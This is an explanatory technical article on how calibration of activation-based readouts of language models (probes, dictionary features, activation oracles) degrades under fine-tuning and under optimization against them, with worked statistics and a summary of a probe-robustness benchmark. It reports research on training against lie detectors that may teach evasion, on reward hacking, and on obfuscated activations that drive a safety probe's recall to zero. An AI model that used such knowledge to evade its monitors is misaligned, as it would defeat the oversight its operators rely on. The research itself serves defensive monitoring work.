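# How readings of a model's internal state lose calibration when the model is trained or optimized against them

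## Three ways to read a model's internal state, and what calibration means for each

A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer passes the next one a vector, usually a few thousand numbers long, called the token's activation at that layer. Activations can hold information that the model's written output leaves out, such as whether a request looks harmful or whether the answer the model is about to give is wrong. A readout is any method that turns activations into a statement about the model.

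An operator may block a request, or an auditor may hold back a model, when a readout indicates some property with enough confidence. This works only as long as the readout is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration can break down when developers train the model further, and especially when they train it or search over its inputs in ways that favour whatever the readout scores well. How it breaks down depends on what the readout measures and what its confidence consists of.

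### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property chosen in advance. They collect texts, label each one as having the property or lacking it, run the texts through the model and save the activations at a fixed layer. For a text of n tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ, a simple linear probe computes

score = σ( (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ + b ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

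Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry in the activation, and b is a constant. The number inside the brackets, the logit, can take any value, and σ maps it to between 0 and 1. Training picks w and b to minimise cross-entropy, a loss that grows steeply when the probe is confident but wrong.

The score can be read as a probability only because of the loss used to train the probe. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, recall the standard result that cross-entropy, averaged over the whole population, is lowest exactly when the outputs equal the true probabilities. This is not guaranteed on a finite training set. Once a network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident, and Guo and colleagues link the overconfidence of large networks to this. A probe with several thousand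 weights and a few hundred training texts can become overconfident in the same way.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes Google DeepMind deployed in user-facing versions of its Gemini model. A misleading score from a deployed probe can interrupt a legitimate request or let a harmful one through.

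### Dictionary features

A probe needs labels from the start, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns without them. It is a small network that re-expresses each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) gives the usual form of the first half, the encoder:

f = ReLU(W z + b).

The input z is the activation after normalisation, and f is a longer list of numbers, with one entry for each direction in the dictionary. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions, each multiplied by its entry in f. The training loss combines the squared error of the rebuilt activation with a penalty on the total size of the entries in f, which drives most of them to zero. Each direction is a dictionary feature, and researchers usually name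 it after training by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

Each feature has an activation strength, which is either zero or a positive number with no upper limit. The loss doesn't measure whether a property is present, so a strength of 4 has no fixed relation to any probability. A 4 on one feature also isn't comparable to a 4 on another. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) lists these differing scales as a weakness of its feature-selection method, because the method may favour a strong but uninformative feature over a weak but informative one.

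Using a single feature as a detector therefore requires deciding how much activity counts as a detection. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) measures how often a feature is active within a text, finds no obvious cutoff for that frequency, and tries candidates from 0.05 to 0.95 to see which agrees best with labelled data. So setting the cutoff requires labels, even though training did not.

### Decoders that answer in text

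An activation oracle is a language model trained to give written answers to ordinary-language questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens. The software rescales the other model's activations to match the magnitude of the oracle's own, then adds them at the placeholder positions in an early layer. The training data is a mix of about a million examples of answering questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification and predicting neighbouring tokens. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned a model to give hints about a secret word without writing it, then asked the oracle for the word.

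The oracle's answer is plain text, with no confidence score or other sign of certainty (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*). Karvonen and colleagues had noted that their oracle, which was not trained to express uncertainty, often answers even when its confidence is low. A user who wants to know the oracle's confidence has to estimate it separately, for instance by asking the same question many times and counting how often the same answer returns.

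A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation without being given a question about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to describe an activation in text and a second to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The description as a whole is scored by how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, but single claims within it can still be false.

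### What it means for a score to be calibrated

A readout that gives scores between 0 and 1 is calibrated if, for every score s,

P(property present | score = s) = s.

If a probe is calibrated, 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 have the property it tests for. Likewise, 80% of the answers that a calibrated decoder gives with 80% confidence are correct. This definition applies directly to a probe's score, but a feature's activation strength must first be converted into a probability, and a decoder's text answer has no probability until someone assigns it one.

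A single case cannot show whether a score is calibrated. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with weather forecasting, where the study of calibration began. It reproduces a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. When the forecaster put the chance of rain between 40 and 49%, it rained on 8 of 15 occasions, or 53%. Those forecasts were slightly too low, which is visible only when they are pooled.

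A readout's calibration also depends on the population of cases. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) defines predictions as calibrated on a particular finite set if their sum equals the number of events that occur in that set. The user can then work out how many events to expect, but not which ones. The equality may fail on another set, even if the readout and the model don't change. Suppose a probe is calibrated on data in which half of the texts have the property, so that a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. In live traffic, only one text in a thousand may have the property. If scores are distributed as before among texts with the property and among texts without it, a score of 0.9 now means odds of 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%.

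### Measuring the error

The standard summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the cases into bins by score, compares the average score in each bin with the observed frequency of the property, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |frequencyₖ − average scoreₖ|,

where nₖ is the number of cases in bin k and N is the total. Take an invented probe that scores 200 texts, with three equal bins covering the range from 0 to 1. To keep the arithmetic short, all texts in a bin get the same score.

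| Score | Texts | Texts with the property | Observed frequency | Gap | Gap × share of texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.50 | 60 | 21 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.050 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.12. This probe overstates the chance of the property in every bin, and by the most in the top bin, where overstatement matters most.

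The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the score pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

The invented probe's Brier score is 0.158. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) shows how this score splits into two terms. The calibration term is the average squared gap between each score and q, the observed frequency at that score, and equals 0.0205 here. The refinement term is the average of q(1 − q), here 0.1375. It shrinks as the frequencies approach 0 or 1, which means the readout is separating the cases more cleanly.

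AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the sorting alone. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) writes it for a probe as the probability that a randomly drawn positive case scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. A value of 0.5 is what coin-flipping would give and 1 is a perfect ranking. With ties counted as half, the invented probe has an AUROC of 0.82. Because only the order of the scores enters, any rescaling that preserves the order leaves AUROC untouched, and Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, draw the consequence that a probe can separate cases well and be miscalibrated, or the reverse. Four readouts of the same 200 texts, 52 of which have the property, show how far the measures can part:

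| Readout | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe above | 0.12 | 0.158 | 0.82 |
| The same probe, with its scores changed to 0.05, 0.35 and 0.65 | 0 | 0.138 | 0.82 |
| 0.26 for every text (the base rate, 52/200) | 0 | 0.192 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 for every text with the property, 0.90 for every other text | 0.66 | 0.599 | 1.00 |

The readout that always gives the base rate is perfectly calibrated but can't help identify which texts have the property. The readout in the bottom row ranks the texts perfectly, and a cutoff at 0.95 would separate the two groups without error, but someone who read its scores as probabilities would think nearly every text had the property.

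Real probes show a milder form of the same gap between ranking and calibration. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained linear probes on four open-weight models to tell correct medical statements from incorrect ones. The mean AUROC was 0.775 on text in the style of the training data. The mean ECE across the four models and four writing styles was 0.341; an ECE under 0.05 is conventionally considered good. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tests monitors meant to detect a model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems. The monitor with the highest AUROC also had the highest ECE, 0.171.

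Raw probe scores are not always so poorly calibrated. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's forecasts of world events would prove correct, and the probes' raw probabilities had a much lower ECE than the confidence the models stated in words. They trained the probes for two of the models on nearly 12,000 forecasts each, compared with 800 statements for the medical probes. The larger training set may explain part of the difference, though stated confidence is also an easy baseline to beat.

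### Thresholds

To act on a score, an operator sets a threshold and intervenes whenever the score exceeds it. The true positive rate is the share of positives (cases with the property) that the threshold flags, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives (cases without it) that it flags. At a threshold of 0.7, the invented probe flags 40 texts: 26 of the 52 positives (50%) and 14 of the 148 negatives (about 9%). Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises the true positive rate to 90% and the false positive rate to 36%. The curve behind AUROC plots the two rates against each other at every threshold.

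A deployed monitor uses only a small part of that curve, usually the part with few false alarms, so it can have a good average and still perform poorly there. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a monitor for language-model agents with an AUROC of 0.957. It caught 64% of the positive cases when false alarms were limited to 5%, and 74% when they were limited to 10%. The study had required at least 80% at both limits.

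If scores are calibrated, the threshold for flagging a text can be set using only the relative harm of each kind of error. Silva Filho and colleagues explain that the best threshold is the harm from a false positive divided by the combined harm from one false positive and one false negative. If a false positive is four times as harmful as a false negative, the threshold is 4/(4+1) = 0.8. This rule gives the wrong decision for the invented probe's 40 texts with a score of 0.9, because only 65% of them are true positives. Flagging them all produces 14 false positives, which do as much harm as 56 false negatives, while leaving them unflagged would produce only 26 false negatives. With a calibrated score of 0.65, these texts would have fallen below the threshold and not been flagged.

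Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of error rates on labelled validation data, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted ten times as heavily as missed attacks. This method does not require calibrated scores, but the scores must continue to mean what they meant on the validation data. To save compute, they also tested sending only requests with middling probe scores to a large language model, rather than checking every request with it. If the probe gives a request an extreme but wrong score, the larger model never checks that request.

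### Calibrators fitted after the fact

If a readout ranks well, its scores can often be repaired without retraining it. A calibrator is a simple function from old scores to new ones, fitted on labelled cases that played no part in training the readout. Guo and colleagues describe three that recur in work on probes:

- Temperature scaling divides the logit z by a single number T, so that the new score is σ(z/T). A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5.
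- Platt scaling fits two numbers, σ(az + b), and can also shift all the scores up or down.
- Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never descends, choosing the steps that come closest to the labels in squared error.

For the invented probe, isotonic regression would map scores of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90 to 0.05, 0.35 and 0.65, the second row of the comparison above. Temperature scaling could not, because it divides the logit by T, and a score of 0.50 has a logit of zero. The middle group would stay at 0.50, although its true frequency is 0.35. Platt scaling could lower that score, but its two parameters are too few to fit all three groups exactly.

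More flexible calibrators need more labels. For a 110-layer image classifier, Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% with temperature scaling and to 5.0% with isotonic regression. Mishra and colleagues fitted each calibrator on only about 100 statements. Platt scaling reduced their mean ECE from 0.341 to 0.135, while isotonic regression reduced it only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted. Platt scaling may have improved calibration more than these figures suggest, because ECE counts chance fluctuations as error. With 100 test statements spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated probe would show an ECE of roughly 0.1.

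All of these methods assume that the labelled cases come from the same distribution as the cases the readout will meet later. Guo and colleagues state this assumption, and Silva Filho and colleagues limit their survey to classifiers used in the setting where they were calibrated, allowing only for changes in base rates or costs. In the experiment with medical probes, a change in writing style was enough to violate the assumption, even though the model stayed the same. For one of the four models, the cutoff that best separated correct from incorrect statements ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. A calibrator fitted on textbook prose would probably misstate the probe's confidence on clinical notes.

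## How optimization changes what a score means

The medical probes lost their calibration when only the writing style changed. Further training changes the model itself, which can alter how often it gives bad answers and what its activations look like when it does. Bayes' rule shows how each change affects what a score means.

### The quantities behind a score

Call a case bad if it has the property that the readout is meant to detect, such as being a false or harmful answer, and good if it does not. Let π be the base rate, the share of all cases that are bad. Let f₁(s) be the share of bad cases that get the score s, and f₀(s) the share of good cases that get it. Then a fraction πf₁(s) of all cases are bad and score s, while a fraction (1 − π)f₀(s) are good and score s. The probability that a case with score s is bad is therefore

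P(bad | s) = πf₁(s) / (πf₁(s) + (1 − π)f₀(s)).

The same rule is easier to use in terms of odds:

P(bad | s) / P(good | s) = π/(1 − π) × f₁(s)/f₀(s).

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more common the score is among bad cases than among good ones.

Take the invented probe that scored 200 texts, 52 of them bad. A score of 0.9 went to 26 of the 52 bad texts and 14 of the 148 good ones, so the likelihood ratio is 0.50/0.095, or about 5.3. Multiplying by the prior odds of 52 to 148 gives odds of 26 to 14, a probability of 65%. If training changes just one of the three quantities, the same score means something else:

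| What changes | Probability that a text scoring 0.9 is bad |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The base rate falls from 26% to 5% | 22% |
| The share of bad texts that score 0.9 falls from 50% to 10% | 27% |
| The share of good texts that score 0.9 doubles to 19% | 48% |

A calibrator fitted before training would return 0.65 in every row, because it is a fixed function of the score, based on π, f₁ and f₀ as they were when it was fitted.

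A change in the base rate alone is easy to correct. As *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows, the likelihood ratio then stays as it was, and the log odds at every score move by the same amount. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, gives the corresponding formula for probabilities. If η is the old probability, p the old base rate and q the new one,

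new probability = (q/p)η / ( (q/p)η + ((1 − q)/(1 − p))(1 − η) ).

With η = 0.65, p = 0.26 and q = 0.05, this gives the 22% in the second row. But the operator has to know the new base rate, which is often what the readout was meant to measure. No such formula exists for changes in f₁ or f₀, so someone has to measure the likelihood ratio again on labelled cases.

### Why a falling flag rate is ambiguous

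Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them bad. A probe with a fixed threshold flags 90% of the bad answers and 1% of the good ones. It flags 90 + 9 = 99 answers, or 9.9% of the total. Of the 901 answers it doesn't flag, 10 are bad, or 1.1%.

The developers train the model further, and the probe now flags only 19 answers in 1,000, or 1.9%. Perhaps the model has improved. If the probe's detection and false-alarm rates are unchanged, about 1% of the answers are now bad, and so are only 0.1% of the cleared ones. But perhaps the model gives as many bad answers as before, and the probe now catches only 10% of them. It would then flag 10 bad answers and 9 good ones, again 19 in all, and 9.2% of the cleared answers would be bad. A mixture of the two is also possible:

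| | Answers flagged | Bad answers among them | Bad answers among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 99 | 90 | 10 of 901 (1.1%) |
| After: 10 bad answers, 90% detected | 19 | 9 | 1 of 981 (0.1%) |
| After: 20 bad answers, 46% detected | 19 | 9 | 11 of 981 (1.1%) |
| After: 100 bad answers, 10% detected | 19 | 10 | 90 of 981 (9.2%) |

The flag rate is the same in the last three rows, and checking the flagged answers by hand would hardly help tell the rows apart, because about half of those answers are bad in each case. The rows differ in the cleared answers, which nobody checks if the probe is used as intended.

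The problem is that one observed number depends on several unknowns. With detection rate d and false-alarm rate a, the flag rate is

flag rate = (d − a)π + a.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this identity to language models that grade other models' answers. Solving it for π gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

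π = (flag rate − a) / (d − a).

An operator who uses the old values, d = 0.9 and a = 0.01, gets a base rate of 1.0% in all three cases after training. The correction gives the most reassuring answer even when the probe has stopped working. Lee and colleagues show that the correction can handle a change in the base rate, but they assume that the grader's error rates on bad and good answers are the same on the new data as on the labelled data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states a similar assumption for reusing one set of error rates across several models. Training against a readout can directly violate that assumption by changing the error rates.

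Measuring d and a again would remove the bias, but the estimate can still be imprecise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that the correction becomes unstable when d − a is small. In the example, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the flag rate moves the estimated base rate by about 0.1 points before training, and by 1.1 points once detection has fallen to 10%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a language-model judge that missed most failures of customer-facing transaction agents. It concludes that a flag rate of zero from such a judge cannot be used to set an upper limit on the true failure rate unless humans label some cases independently.

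### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) cites the law as a reason to worry about using lie detectors in training, since a model might learn to evade the detector instead of becoming truthful. The law does not explain why the measure fails. Following Manheim and Garrabrant, *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms, which affect calibration differently.

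Regressional Goodhart, the mildest form, needs only an imperfect correlation between the measure and the goal. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get some tall players who are not very good. *Embedded Agency* suggests a Bayesian remedy, which works exactly for a calibrated readout. Suppose a developer samples answers from an unchanged model and keeps each one with a probability k(s) that depends only on its score. This multiplies both πf₁(s) and (1 − π)f₀(s) by k(s), which cancels out of Bayes' rule. Fewer bad answers remain, but an answer that scores 0.3 is as likely to be bad as before, so a well-fitted calibrator remains valid.

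Calibration is at risk when optimization produces cases that were rare or absent in the data used to fit the calibrator. In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes cases outside the range where the score correlated with the goal, and few labelled examples exist there. In causal Goodhart, optimization changes something that correlated with the goal but did not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be longer. Training for length then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, if a probe has learned to associate a cautious tone with truthfulness, false answers in a cautious tone will score as if they were true. The proportion of good cases at each score has changed, so the old calibrator is wrong.

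The fourth mechanism is adversarial Goodhart, in which the model being trained manipulates the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes this as unlikely in its own experiments, because the models were too weak, but plausible for more capable ones.

A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how optimization can magnify an error that hardly mattered before. A model has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time, and their chances of being acceptable are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times that chance plus 0.4 times a spurious score. Let the spurious score be 1 for the rare answer and 0 for the others. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest reward. Training multiplies each answer's original probability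 by exp(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where a larger β means stronger optimization:

| Strength of optimization | Share of the rare answer | Average chance of being acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 2% | 0.74 |
| β = 10 | 9% | 0.82 |
| β = 50 | 86% | 0.47 |

Moderate optimization improves the answers, because it mostly moves probability from the second answer to the first, but strong optimization makes them worse than they were before optimization.

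Suppose someone had fitted an isotonic calibrator, whose output never falls as the reward rises, to a large labelled sample from the original model. It cannot give the highest reward a lower probability than the second-highest, so it assigns 0.88 to both. That was nearly right for the original model, which seldom gave the highest-reward answer. At β = 50 the calibrator still assigns about 0.88 on average, but the true figure is 0.47. Training has changed only how often the model gives each answer, not how acceptable each answer is. A calibrator whose output could fall could have assigned 0.4 to the highest reward, if the labelled sample contained enough copies of an answer that the original model gives 2% of the time.

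How badly a measure fails also depends on how large its errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the effect is weak. If very large errors are common enough that the error distribution has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, and the highest scores come mainly from large errors. Measuring the average error on ordinary cases would not reveal this.

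*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a gap of this kind in a model trained for legal reasoning. The training reward favoured surface features such as citations and legal phrasing. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, it rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while a separate measure of the true reward stayed near zero. The training reward was not a readout of activations, but any score that stands in for the real goal can diverge from it in the same way.

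### Four kinds of pressure on a readout

Optimization pressure is any training or search that favours outputs or activations that a readout scores well. Ordinary fine-tuning does not apply this pressure deliberately, but it can still make a readout less reliable, so it is a useful baseline for training or search that does.

When developers fine-tune a model for an unrelated purpose, both its outputs and its activations can change. The training doesn't favour misreadings of the model's internal state, so any that occur are side effects and can go in either direction. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that probes left unchanged after a model update often deteriorate after fine-tuning but rarely after quantization, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision.

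Developers deliberately put pressure on a readout when they use it to label or reward outputs. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, had a model write five answers to each prompt and scored them with a toxicity probe. They labelled the lowest-scoring answer as preferred and the highest-scoring one as rejected, then trained the model to favour the preferred answers. The training signal specifies only which text is better, but training on it changes the model's activations as well as its outputs because both depend on the same weights.

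A model can improve its score by changing its activations only if the readout is applied to those activations. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) calculated rewards from the original base model's activations as it processed the trained model's text, so the trained model could raise its reward only by writing something different. Cundy and Gleave likewise applied their lie detector to the original model's activations when reporting its scores. A trained model can still mislead such a readout by learning to write false answers that the original model represents much as it represents true ones.

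If the readout instead reads the model in training, a reward can also favour updates that shift the activations without changing the text. Training lowers the loss by following a gradient, which is the list of rates at which a quantity changes as each of its inputs changes. No gradient passes through the readout, so the model can find a helpful shift only by chance. Steven Byrnes's post *In Highly Contingent Defense of Interpretability in the Loop* (2026) discusses a design that offers more protection, in which the reward does not directly update the part of the system that the readout reads. Ordinary language models have no such separation. Byrnes concedes that even with it, if the system happens to deceive in a way that escapes the readout, the reward will make it do so more often. Neel Nanda's post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) leaves open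 how much harder a probe is to break when training gets no gradient through it.

The most direct form of training pressure puts the readout into the loss and differentiates through it. In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz minimised

L = L_LM + λ · p(h),

where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting text, p(h) is the probe's toxicity score for the averaged activation h, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They kept the probe's own weights fixed. For a linear probe with p(h) = σ(w·h + b), the gradient of the penalty with respect to the activation is

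λ · p(h) · (1 − p(h)) · w.

Gradient descent therefore pushes the activation in the direction −w, which lowers the score fastest. The training texts in this experiment were fixed comments from a dataset, so the penalty can fall only if the activations change. The outputs can then change too, because later layers compute them from those activations. But w is only one of many directions, and the activations can move along it while information about toxicity survives in others, so the model may not become less toxic as hoped.

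Someone deliberately searching against a readout looks for cases that are still bad but that the readout scores as good. The search may leave the weights alone and vary only the input. This can change both the activations and the output, but the searcher usually wants to keep the bad output and change only its score. The cases found this way may not resemble the bad cases used to measure the detection rate, so that rate can be almost useless for predicting how many of them the readout will catch. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) reduced a probe's recall, the share of bad cases it catches, from 100% to 0% in one setting. Detectors of unusual activations were also vulnerable, although some probe designs resisted the attacks better.

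### What recalibration can repair

After an update, the operator can label some new cases and use them to fit a new calibrator to the old readout's scores. This works well if training changed the scale of the scores but not their order. Suppose an update adds 2 to every logit of the invented probe. Its scores of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90 become 0.45, 0.88 and 0.99, and its ECE rises from 0.12 to 0.43, but its AUROC stays at 0.82. Platt scaling can subtract the 2 to restore the old scores exactly, or also correct some of the original calibration error.

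Real updates can come close to this. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept a probe and its threshold fixed while replacing the model underneath. In one case, false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12% of harmless prompts, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. Choosing a new threshold brought the false-alarm rate back to its target.

The usual calibrators cannot restore a lost ranking because they are monotone, meaning that if case A scores higher than case B, A's new score cannot be lower than B's. A strictly increasing calibrator therefore leaves AUROC unchanged. One with flat steps, such as isotonic regression, can turn a wrong ordering into a tie but not into the right ordering.

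In the extreme case, bad and good cases have the same distribution of scores. Then f₁(s)/f₀(s) = 1 at every score, so Bayes' rule gives P(bad | s) = π, the base rate. AUROC is 0.5, as Tasche notes for any uninformative score. The best a calibrator can do is assign every case the base rate, which does not help identify the bad ones.

A milder version appears in the last row of the table of 1,000 answers, where detection has fallen to 10%. Of the 19 flagged answers, 10 are bad, and of the 981 cleared answers, 90 are bad. A new calibrator could correctly assign a probability of being bad of 0.53 to the first group and 0.092 to the second, but 90 of the 100 bad answers would still be indistinguishable from the good answers in the cleared group. A low ECE after recalibration is therefore poor evidence that a readout still works. The operator also needs the detection rate at the threshold in use.

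Shire and Kim cite two studies that illustrate the difference. Using constructed scores, Varshney found that a new threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost when all scores shifted together, but less than half of the accuracy lost when the signal weakened. Sahoo and colleagues simulated drift in the inputs to a toxicity classifier and found that its AUROC fell to chance while its confidence stayed high.

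A single calibrator may also not be enough, even if the ranking within each group of cases stays intact. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) tested probes in other languages after training them on English problems to predict whether a model would answer correctly. The probes still ranked many problems usefully, but the same score corresponded to different success rates in different languages. A single calibrator would average over these differences and could be wrong for every language. Training might have a similar effect if it shifted the scores of some kinds of bad answer more than others.

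Fitting a new calibrator properly requires new labels. Tasche shows that without them the problem has no unique solution, even if the new base rate is known, because more than one transformation of the old probabilities gives an average equal to that rate. Choosing one transformation requires an assumption about how the distribution has changed, such as that only the base rate is different.

A calibrator also receives only the score, so it can't recover information the readout missed. If the activations have shifted but still carry that information (drift), a new probe trained on the updated model's activations may rank the cases well again. The change is called erasure if no newly trained readout of the same kind can recover the information.

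## Calibration lost to ordinary fine-tuning, and how it is repaired

To judge how much harm training against a probe does, we first need to know how much a frozen probe (one left unchanged after the model is updated) deteriorates when nobody trains against it.

### Twelve routine updates

Evan Duan measured this in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, using two open-weight chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Duan trained linear probes on each model's activations at the last token of a prompt to detect four properties of the prompt: whether it is harmful, whether it contains personal information, whether it is truly unsafe or only sounds unsafe (the refusal probe), and whether the stakes are high. For each property, Duan trained five probes at each of six layers, using different subsamples of the data.

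Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization. The other seven used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, while leaving the original weights unchanged. Duan trained one adapter on general instructions, one on safety and refusals, and one on rewriting text to remove personal information. Duan tested each both as a separate add-on and merged into the model's weights, which made six updates. The seventh, QLoRA, was a safety adapter trained on top of a quantized model.

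After each update, Duan ran the same test prompts through the new model and scored the new activations with the old probe. This gave 2,520 before-and-after comparisons. Duan counted a loss of 0.05 or more in AUROC as a big drop, and a final AUROC below 0.70 as an operational failure. Every probe had started with an AUROC of 0.75 or higher.

| Update | Comparisons | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
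|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Quantization methods are designed to preserve the model's outputs, and Duan suggests that this also keeps the activations nearly the same. Fine-tuning has no such constraint. Merged adapters damaged the same probes as separate ones, and by almost exactly the same amount, so the damage comes from the change in the weights and not from how the software applies it. With any cutoff for a big drop from 0.03 to 0.07, fewer than 7% of the quantization comparisons show one, compared with more than 35% in each fine-tuning group.

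The percentages are less precise than the number of comparisons suggests. All 1,680 fine-tuning comparisons come from eight adapters, four for each model, and the five probes for a property at a given layer share most of their training data. When Duan trained the safety adapter with three different random seeds, the median change in AUROC varied by up to 0.024. A single unusual training run is therefore an unlikely explanation for the loss, but this variation is about two-thirds the size of the median loss of 0.037.

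### Which probes fail

The damage varied widely with the property being detected:

| Probe | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Change in detection at 1% false alarms | Change in detection at 5% false alarms | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | −13.8 points | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | −8.7 points | 35.9% | 4.3% |
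| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | −6.9 points | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | −1.7 points | 7.9% | 0% |

These figures include the quantization comparisons, so they understate the effect of fine-tuning. Quantization caused only 16 big drops across all four kinds of probe, while the personal-information probes alone had 360. At least 82% of the fine-tuning comparisons for those probes were therefore big drops. These probes have a high rate of operational failure partly because they start low enough that a loss of 0.15 takes them below 0.70.

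Duan offers two possible reasons for their fragility. Details such as names and numbers may be represented along directions in which activations vary little, which training could easily disturb. Some of the adapters had also been trained specifically on text containing personal information. But the refusal probes stayed fairly stable even after training on refusals, so training a behaviour does not always spoil the probe for it.

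That stability may not carry over to other settings. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, also tested frozen probes on two Qwen2.5 models after refusal training, using the dataset Duan used for the refusal probes. According to Shire and Kim's summary, standard probes lost 5.1 to 9.7 points of AUROC, averaged across layers, after the models were fine-tuned on only 256 or 512 examples.

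The harmfulness probes lost a median of only 0.024 in AUROC, but 10 percentage points of detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. Choosing a new threshold would not recover those 10 points, because detection was already measured with a threshold set for the updated model. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because the test set had only about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% limit permits a single false alarm.

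Duan also recorded expected calibration error, but reports the effects of the updates only as AUROC and detection rates. The benchmark therefore shows how much of the ranking was lost, which the usual calibrators cannot restore, but not how far off the probabilities were.

Checking every probe after every update takes labelled data, so Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail. The predictor used only information available before the updated model was tested, such as the layer, the type of update and the geometry of the original activations. For a type of update absent from its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a model not in that data, it did only slightly better than the table (0.67 against 0.64).

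### Alarm rates can change while the ranking holds

Shire and Kim come closer to measuring calibration because they kept both the probe and its threshold fixed. Before the update, they had set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Their main results cover 18 comparisons between publicly released models, and AUROC changed so little that all 18 probes would have met Duan's criteria.

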